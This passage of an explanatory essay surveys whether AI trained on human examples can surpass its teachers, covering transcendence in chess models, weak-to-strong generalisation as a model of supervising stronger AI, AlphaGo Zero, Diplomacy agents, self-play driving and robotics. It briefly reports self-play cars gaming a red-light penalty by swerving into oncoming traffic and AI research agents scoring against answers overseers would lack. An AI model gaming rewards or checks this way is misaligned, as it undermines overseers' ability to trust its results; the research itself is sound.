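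Suppose that on every question 45% of the experts give the right answer, while 30% make one mistake and 25% make another. A model that samples at τ = 1 is right 45% of the time, but its most probable answer is always right. If instead 60% of the experts share one mistake and 40% are right, the most probable answer is always wrong, and lowering the temperature makes the model worse than a randomly chosen expert.

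| Temperature | Model is right when experts split 45/30/25 | Model is right when 60% share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The model cannot distinguish these two situations, because its training data show only how common each answer is. Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence occurs at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the most probable answer beats the best expert.

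Voting can help even with a single expert. Suppose a tired driver knows the best next stop but picks one of ten stops at random 30% of the time. The best stop still gets 73% of the driver's choices, and each of the other nine gets 3%, so a model trained on those choices and sampled at low temperature almost always picks the best stop.

Voting also helps when specialists guess outside their own field. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of question, each with twenty possible answers, and each of ten experts has mastered a different kind. Every expert is right 14.5% of the time overall. On any given question, the specialist's vote and the other experts' lucky guesses together give the right answer 14.5% of the probability, while each wrong answer gets 4.5%. The right answer wins the vote every time because the other nine experts spread their guesses across all the answers.

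### Chess players who blunder differently

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using language models with 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They made training sets from about a billion human games on the website Lichess, including only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

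Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three strength levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. These two models outperformed their training data only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform its data at any temperature.

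To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games by the 1000-rated model and compared its low-temperature moves with moves it would have sampled at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This is consistent with amateurs playing sensibly for most of a game and then blundering. If different players blunder in different ways, lowering the temperature acts like a vote among them, which removes the blunders and leaves the sensible moves.

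Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players' errors were not diverse enough. They write that a 1000-rated player resembles "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Stronger players' remaining mistakes may come from things that none of them understand, and a vote cannot correct such mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, the moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose.

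That evidence is suggestive but thin, because it comes from three datasets and the measure counts variety among good moves as well as bad ones. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Since the two successful models reached about the same level from different data, a small network that can't see the board may struggle to get much beyond 1500, which is still an amateur's rating.

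The experiment shows how whole games can improve while the individual moves remain familiar. A low-temperature model plays the move it predicts its demonstrators would most likely make, so most of its moves are ones a person would have made. It outplays those people because it makes their usual move more consistently than they do.

### Choosing a specialist and joining facts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three routes to transcendence. One is voting, which it calls *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model gives the answer of whichever expert knows the subject. In *skill generalisation*, it combines knowledge from several experts to answer a question that none of them could.

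To study these separately, they built an artificial world in which they controlled what everyone knew. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. The network contained about 25,000 entities, such as people and countries, and 54,500 facts linking them. Simulated experts wrote simple sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss", and a language model trained on these sentences had to complete the facts.

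In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had a false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it gave its most probable answers. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The most probable answer was usually right because, for a typical fact, about twenty experts agreed on the truth while the other eighty gave many different wrong names. This result depends on the experts making independent errors, which the researchers built into the simulation. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions.

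Skill selection can let a model outperform the people it copied if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about both fields, a copy that samples at temperature 1 also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. At the same temperature, it now beats both experts, because Proposition 1 doesn't apply when some experts are more likely than others to answer a given question.

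For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

average of (*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*ᵦ(*x*)) × (*g*ₐ(*x*) − *g*ᵦ(*x*)) > 0,

where *r* is an expert's expected reward on question *x* and *g* is the share of the text about *x* that comes from that expert. In plain terms, the better-informed expert must tend to be the one who writes more. On a subject where uninformed people do most of the writing, the copy learns their misconceptions.

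In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and gave each expert knowledge of 1% or 10% of the network. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas, the model completed nearly all the facts correctly. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they did not know.

Combining knowledge was harder. Abreu and colleagues tested the model on questions that required two linked facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew which award that person had won, but no expert knew both. The model had learned nearly all the single facts and had seen up to 80,000 examples of two-fact questions that a single expert could answer. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a shortcut that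 ignored the first fact and guessed a common answer of the right type. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37%.

Abreu and colleagues argue that a model should learn to join facts when this is simpler than memorising the answers. With about 54,500 single facts and 80,000 two-fact examples, a table of single facts plus a rule for joining them is shorter than a list of all the examples, unless the rule is very long. The model still failed on nearly two-thirds of the questions, so its training evidently did not find the simplest explanation.

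Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model could write down the screenwriter's name before giving the award. This chain of thought split a question that no expert could answer into two questions that could each be answered by some expert. At each step, the model only had to select an existing fact, which it did well.

Abreu and colleagues leave out a fourth possibility, which they call skill discovery. All three of their routes start with knowledge that someone in the group already has.

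### Strong students with weak teachers

A related line of research trains a capable model on the answers of a less capable one. When the student ends up better than its teacher, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the original experiments, which OpenAI ran on models that are now several generations old. They were meant to imitate a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

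Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers to a task and used its predictions, mistakes included, to train a larger one. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers. They measured success as the share of the gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the same student would have scored 80% if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

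GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on a set of language tasks when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2. When Burns and colleagues added a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions, the figure rose to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

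The students outperformed their teachers because they did not copy them exactly. Larger students reproduced fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. When the gap in ability was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to learn the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, this training should produce a perfect imitation of the teacher and recover none of the gap.

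Before learning from the teacher, these students had been trained on an enormous amount of human text, much of it by people who were better at the task than the teacher. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and warn that it may have made their results too optimistic. A student that outperforms a GPT-2-level teacher may still be well within the range of ability it learned from human text.

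*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's ability to outperform its teacher depends heavily on its initial training. The researchers took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another at successive points in that training, then trained each snapshot on a weaker model's judgements of which answers were helpful or harmless. The earliest snapshots failed to beat their teachers. Later ones succeeded, but their accuracy eventually levelled off, which Yao and colleagues attribute to errors in the teacher's labels.

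### Which of the teacher's errors the student learns

Theory explains this by dividing the teacher's errors into those the student can reproduce and those it cannot. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for simple learners whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, measuring error as the average squared difference from the truth. In the main case they study,

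teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part,

student's error = inherited part + *A*,

where *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore wins exactly when the part it filters out is larger than *A*. In one of their examples, the teacher's error is 5 and *A* is 2. If the student filters out 4 and inherits 1, its error is 3. If it filters out 1 and inherits 4, its error is 6 and it does worse than the teacher. Knowing how accurate the teacher is does not settle which of these will happen.

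*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a similar account for pretrained models. The harmful errors are in the parts of the task that the student's main learned features cover but the teacher's do not.

The problem of shared mistakes returns when a model learns from several teachers. Li and Cai show that disagreements between teachers reveal how their errors differ but not the error they share. If the true answer were different by some amount and every teacher's error changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, their labels would stay the same. Detecting a shared error therefore requires some correct labels, though often not many, no matter how many unlabelled examples are available.

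Other theoretical work tries to establish how large the gain can be. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the expected gain to how much the student disagrees with the teacher after training. Their analysis also suggests that more confident student predictions help, much as a lower temperature does. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error in a simplified network can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 would give a student error of 0.01. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve at all. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that with plentiful data the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training,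 but training for too long can undo the benefit.

### What replications found

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with openly available models, using 12 pairs of teacher and student on 15 language tasks. The students began at 75.1% accuracy on average, and their teachers, which had already trained on the tasks, scored 79.2%. After learning from the teachers, the students scored 82.5%, while students trained on correct answers scored 86.3%. Learning from the teachers therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the teachers and the students trained on correct answers, much as in the original study.

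Goel and colleagues then looked at where the improvement came from. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right, the weakly taught student was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge. On questions where the reverse was true, it was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned something from the teacher. A student that always followed whichever source was right would have scored 89.2%.

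Gains were larger when teacher and student made different mistakes, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the chess results and the theory of voting. But when Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A panel of strong models may therefore correct fewer mistakes than its size suggests.

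Later attempts to close the gap have had mixed results. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic spent seven days in 2026 tuning four earlier methods to predict which chat answers people prefer. The best recovered 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents then developed a method that recovered 97%. This method also worked for checking mathematics and code, but another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods with a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

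The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The students never trained on correct answers, but the search for a good training method relied on scores calculated from those answers. People supervising a system on questions they cannot answer would have no such scores.

### What copying can and cannot exceed

Voting and skill selection can both outperform the best individual, as the experiments with chess and invented facts show. But they only produce answers that somebody in the group might have given. An ideal referee who picked the group's best available answer to every question would do at least as well. The result of many steps can still be new, since forty common moves may make up a chess game that nobody has played.

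Joining facts goes further, because the model can state a conclusion that no expert could reach alone, though it still follows from what the experts know collectively. In the knowledge-graph experiment, the model could say who had won an award but could not have learned of an award that none of the experts had heard of. Weak-to-strong training has a similar limit. A student that recovers the whole gap only matches what it would have achieved if trained on correct answers, although Goel and colleagues' figures suggest a good teacher can add a little to that.

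A method that nobody has used is harder to reach by any of these routes. A model might combine known parts into one, but the experiment tested only pairs of facts, and the model often failed even at those. Voting works against unusual ideas. If one player in a hundred sees a brilliant sacrifice, sampling at temperature 1 will produce it about once in a hundred attempts, and sampling near zero almost never will. Zhang and colleagues say that their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. To tell a brilliant new move from a blunder, a model needs evidence besides how often people play it, such as the results of a Go program's games against itself.

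## Human examples against trial and error in games, driving and robotics

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, became arguably the strongest Go player in history without studying any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) introduced the program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* and warned that even reliable data from experts may limit how well systems that learn from it can perform. DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), describes the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

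David Silver, one of the program's designers, later extended the argument beyond Go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level. But they think imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks", because the data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They see the same limit when experts judge an agent's actions in advance, since experts will mark down good strategies that they don't appreciate. They would rather base rewards on measurements from the world, such as exam results for a language tutor or tensile strength for a system that designs materials.

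Silver and Sutton write that an AI that copied the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that copied the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from one way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world, and they argue that machines will have to do the same.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. It aims to build a superintelligence that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself, Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn's later article, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sequoia Capital, an investor, describes the approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as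 reinforcement learning with "no pre-training, no human data".

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in the position and produces a probability for every move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Before choosing a move, the program searches possible continuations of the game, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability.

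The search consists of 1,600 short simulations for each move. A simulation starts from the current position and at every turn picks the move with the largest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + visits),

where *P* is the network's probability for the move, "visits" counts the earlier simulations that tried it, and "total visits" counts those that tried any move from that position. *Q* is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, and *c* is a constant that controls how readily the search tries something new. When the simulation reaches a position it hasn't seen before, the network evaluates it, and that value goes into the averages for every move along the path.

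This formula can lead the search away from the move that the network rates highest. Suppose *c* is 1 and the network gives one move a probability of 90%. After 100 visits, that move has an average value of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.9 × 10/101, or about 0.19. A move that the network gives only 2%, and that the search hasn't tried, has a total of 0.02 × 10/1 = 0.20, so the next simulation tries it. If it leads to a position worth 0.4, its total rises to about 0.50 and the search keeps returning to it. The program chooses which move to play according to how often the simulations tried each one, so it may well play a move to which the network gave a very low probability.

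The program then learns from games against itself. Let *m*(*a*) be the share of the search's visits that went to move *a*, *p*(*a*) the network's probability for that move, *v* its prediction of the winner, and *z* the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss). Training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *m*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights. The first part teaches the network to predict who wins. The second is behaviour cloning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. Because the search usually chooses stronger moves than the network would alone, the network is always copying a better player than itself. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

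AlphaGo Zero also depended on imitation, but it had no human demonstrator, and it corrected its evaluations against the results of finished games. Each round of training produced 25,000 games, and a new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was capturing stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of influence and territory. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then began to choose previously unknown variations over them. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

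### The same network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server. It chose the human move in 60.4% of test positions, more than any earlier system. It also predicted professional players' moves and the winners of their games better than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

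This is a fair test of copying because the two networks had the same structure. It shows that predicting expert moves more accurately doesn't make a player stronger. But one network kept improving by playing itself, while the other learned from a fixed collection of human games and stopped. The result therefore doesn't show whether human games would be a bad place to *start*.

The most famous result is harder to interpret. After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The older program had learned first from human games, but it also had an older network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same set of games, two improvements in the newer design added about 600 rating points each. Much of the 100–0 margin may therefore have come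 from the newer design.

They then trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it against its predecessors. On the scale they used, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes, at the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes, at the start | 3,739 |
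| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | None | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master showed that a program can start by copying people and still go far beyond them, provided that it then searches and learns from results. It used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned from human games and used some hand-designed features. In January 2017 it won all 60 online games it played against the strongest professionals.

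AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, roughly what its 327-point rating lead predicts. Master started from human play, but the programs also differed in their inputs and in how they evaluated positions, so the match can't show how much of the lead was due to the human examples.

Search during play made a much bigger difference. Without it, the 40-day network, which had learned from 29 million games, lost more than 2,000 points and fell slightly below the 2015 program.

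### Where Move 37 came from

AlphaGo baffled experts with move 37 in its match against Lee Sedol. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players normally prefer the third or fourth. DeepMind estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000.

Kahn explains Silver's wish to discard human knowledge by saying that human raters would probably have disapproved of Move 37. That is a good argument against relying on raters, but a weaker one against human examples, because the program that played the move had started from human examples. Its move-choosing network first learned to predict expert moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network learned, from games the program had played against itself, to predict the winner, and the search combined the two networks.

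Training with a KL penalty can also easily teach a system to play a move that people would play once in 10,000 times. It is harder to know that the move deserves a high reward. AlphaGo could estimate that from the results of its own games, while the commentators had only their experience of human games.

### Searching without leaving human play behind

A designer does not always have to choose between a human-like player and a strong one, although most of these comparisons set one against the other. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that adding some search to a copy of human play can make it both stronger and more human-like.

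Programs that only copy good players tend to be weaker than those players. Each of the Maia chess programs learned from people in a narrow rating range. The weakest programs seem to outplay the people they learned from by averaging out individual mistakes. But the strongest, which learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, played clearly below their level except in very fast games, where people have little time to think ahead. In Go, programs that copied top experts and masters reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

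Jacob and colleagues gave these copies a search like AlphaGo Zero's, with the human-trained network supplying the probabilities and values. This search works roughly like a KL penalty, because it favours moves that have high estimated value and that the network already rates as probable. Raising the constant *c* keeps the result closer to human play and gives less weight to the estimated values.

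With a moderate pull towards human play and only 50 simulations per move, search raised the proportion of human moves that the strongest Maia chess program predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. A network trained on professional Go games improved from 57.8% to 58.5%. These were small improvements on the best copies of human play available, and the versions with search won more than 85% of their games against the copies alone. When the researchers made the pull towards human play too weak, the chess program's accuracy fell to 52.4%, lower than without search.

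The improvement in prediction was greatest for stronger players and only 0.2 percentage points for those rated around 1100. This makes sense if better players plan further ahead. A model that learns only which move usually comes next misses some of the planning behind the move, and a little search restores some of it.

These results suggest that a program trained to copy human players is weak partly because it doesn't copy their method. Good chess players look ahead, which a network that answers in a single step doesn't do. However, Jacob and colleagues measured strength against other programs, not against people, and they aimed to match strong human players. Their experiment gives no evidence that a program kept this close to human play could match AlphaGo Zero.

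### When human conventions are part of the task

Chess and Go are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, a perfect strategy never loses on average, whatever the opponent does, so what a program learns by playing against itself will also work against people. This guarantee does not hold when players have to cooperate.

Diplomacy shows the difference. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to control at least 18 of its 34 supply centres. Everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly. Players usually need allies to make progress, although only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version used for research, players can't talk to each other, so they have to guess one another's intentions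 from the moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA only by having it play against itself. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, in which a turn can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. DORA averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. It became superhuman at this version without human examples, much as programs did in Go.

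The same method did badly in the seven-player game. A single DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11%, below the equal share of 14.3%. But a single SearchBot did even worse against six DORAs, scoring just 1.1%, so DORA's low score wasn't simply due to weak play.

DORA played badly even with other versions of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues repeated the training from a different random starting point, then tested one agent from each run in games with six from the other. The single agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%. Each run had apparently settled on its own conventions, such as which of two allies attacks and which supports. Either convention works if all the agents follow it, but an agent that follows a different one supports attacks that its ally doesn't make.

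An agent that started from human play and then improved by playing against itself scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. Starting from human examples had led it to conventions that worked with other human-like players. But it scored only 3.2% against six DORAs.

A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), kept the human influence throughout training. Its agent, Diplodocus, learned from games against itself, with a KL penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate human play. When planning, it treated the other players as a mixture of types, some sticking closely to human habits and others more focused on winning. It applied only a very small penalty when choosing its own orders, so it could anticipate human play without limiting itself to the moves people would make.

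The researchers tested DORA, two versions of Diplodocus and a fourth agent in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the machine. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. The fourth agent, which was trained to respond as well as possible to a simple copy of human play, ranked sixth with 23%, and DORA ranked 32nd with 13%.

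Each agent's margin of error was about four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and other evidence supports it. DORA's predictions of human moves got worse as it trained, while Diplodocus got stronger and kept predicting them well. Three expert players who reviewed the games, without knowing which agent was which, each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with.

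Conventions are part of the task whenever success depends on what other people expect. Bakhtin and colleagues' clearest example is that agents that had to invent a language for a cooperative game would almost certainly not invent English, and so would be useless partners for an English speaker. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local custom about who goes first, even if self-play has taught it a different custom that would work just as well among copies of itself.

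In such tasks, human examples teach the agent people's customs, which it can't learn by practising alone. This benefit is separate from learning to play well, and it remains after the agent becomes better than its teachers. An agent that could practise with real people might learn their customs by trial and error, but it would need many patient partners.

### Learning to drive without human drivers

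Driving combines both kinds of problem. A car has to control its own movement, which it can practise alone, and share the road with people who expect certain behaviour. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested how far practice could go without any recordings of human driving. Their system, Gigaflow, trained a single policy to control all the vehicles in a simulated world.

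Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that Gigaflow's simulated cars covered more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and driving off the road. On three sets of test routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100. The score combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for violations. Gigaflow's policy had therefore learned to finish nearly every route with few violations, even though it had never seen a person drive.

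Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their two models did much worse, scoring between 17 and 30 on the same routes. They were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had trained on a map of Tartu, whereas Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's own maps. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the limits of self-play, but the individual failures are informative.

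The training penalised cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red. But each line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the cars learned to drive round the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the others happened because CARLA and the training simulator defined the offence differently. A car trained to copy human drivers would have been unlikely to learn to avoid a red light by driving on the wrong side of the road.

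The cars' behaviour at stop signs was more reasonable. The researchers had chosen not to penalise cars for failing to stop, because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are far more common in Tartu. The cars still learned to give way, since they lost points for collisions. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for someone, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned much of the purpose of stop signs through trial and error, but not the custom of always stopping at them.

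Researchers disagree about whether to correct this kind of drift with human data. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that cars trained only to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, so it rewards them for staying close to a model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that anchoring a policy to recorded behaviour prevents it from exploring freely beyond those recordings. The Diplomacy results support anchoring to human data where cars must negotiate with human drivers, but are less relevant to skills such as steering out of a skid, where the physics does not depend on other drivers.

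Gigaflow's scores don't show how well it would drive around real people, because its test traffic was simulated too. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's simulated pedestrians and cyclists also moved according to the same equations as its cars. A policy could do very well in such a simulation and still misjudge a real child who runs into the road.

### What clear rules and cheap practice contribute

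AlphaGo Zero had no human examples, but its designers gave it the rules of Go, which determined the legal moves, the position each move would lead to and the winner at the end. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. Because it had the exact rules, its simulations and reward were always accurate.

The rules also made practice very fast. Two people playing two-hour games without a break would need about 1,100 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Similarly, one of the Tartu driving models gained 630 years of experience in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. That is enough practice for a learner to discover nearly everything through its own mistakes.

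For driving, somebody has to build the simulator and write the rewards, and errors in either can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. In Sisask and colleagues' early experiments, the cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip. The policies also made no meaningful progress in CARLA, because they had learned to drive one particular simulated car, until the researchers randomly varied how strongly the cars responded to steering and acceleration.

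*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents self-play in simulation as an alternative to copying human drivers. It reports that the resulting policies transferred to real-world observations after some adjustment to how they processed visual input. The method uses a version of DAgger, the interactive copying technique, because learning directly from images by trial and error needs far more practice.

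Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning agents never progressed from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems with vague ones. That is partly why researchers turned to human data. Silver and Sutton expect agents that act in the real world and learn from its measurements to handle such problems, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't show that they will. Even their example from mathematics, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 proofs created by people before it generated 100 million of its own. It also had a formal proof checker, which is about the closest equivalent in mathematics to the rules of Go.

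### Robots that learn from both

A real robot can't make 4.9 million attempts at a task, because attempts take time, wear out parts and sometimes break things. Simulators often get the details of contact between objects wrong. Human examples are therefore especially useful in robotics, even when the designers want the robot to outperform the people it learns from.

Luo, Xu and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained robot arms on tasks such as fitting a memory module into a computer's motherboard. A person first demonstrated the task, then watched the robot practise and took over the controls when it got into trouble. The robot learned from these demonstrations and corrections, and from a reward for completing the task.

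After one to two and a half hours of training per task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and finished 1.8 times as fast.

The gain in speed comes from the outcome reward. A person who guides a robot arm by remote control tends to move slowly and hesitate, and a clone learns to hesitate too. A discounted reward is worth more the sooner the robot finishes. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, success after 100 steps counts for 0.37 of its full value, while success after 50 steps counts for 0.61. Training therefore favors dropping the hesitation, which the robot can do without handling the part in an unfamiliar way.

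Human help mainly saved time. A robot moving its arm at random would almost never fit the module into its slot, so it would rarely earn a reward to learn from. Demonstrations got it close to success from the beginning, and corrections kept it from wasting practice on hopeless positions. Like AlphaGo Master, the robot started from human examples and then improved further through rewards for results.

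### When people learn from the machine

Methods that look alien at first can become familiar. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess, changed how people play Go and chess. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues looked for this change in professional Go. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

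The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to make more moves that had never been played before, and these new moves became more likely to be good. The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but the timing fits, and professionals now routinely train with them.

The limit that human judgment sets on approval-based training could rise as people learn. Overseers who would have rejected a Go move in 2015 might approve it today because they have seen it work and understand why. But the new ideas in Go came from programs that had learned from results, and overseers came to understand them afterwards.

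Some ideas that AI systems discover may be too hard for people to learn. Silver and Sutton warn that moving away from human ways of thinking could make AI systems harder to interpret, and Jacob and colleagues note that people find some moves by self-taught programs hard to understand even when they can query the program's analysis. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn such ideas. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts and kept those that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

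Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions, although they had seen only the moves, with no explanation in words. The sample is tiny, and the researchers had already discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's play would remain beyond a grandmaster's understanding.

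## Human examples against trial and error in language models

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and the first two are forms of copying. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce worked solutions and other example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer against the known one or run the code on test cases, so this stage can use an outcome reward without a human judge. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

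Training on worked solutions in the middle stage lets the model write sensible attempts from the start of trial and error, so some of them earn a reward. But copying may also bias the model toward human ways of solving problems and keep it from finding others.

### What happened when DeepSeek left out the worked solutions

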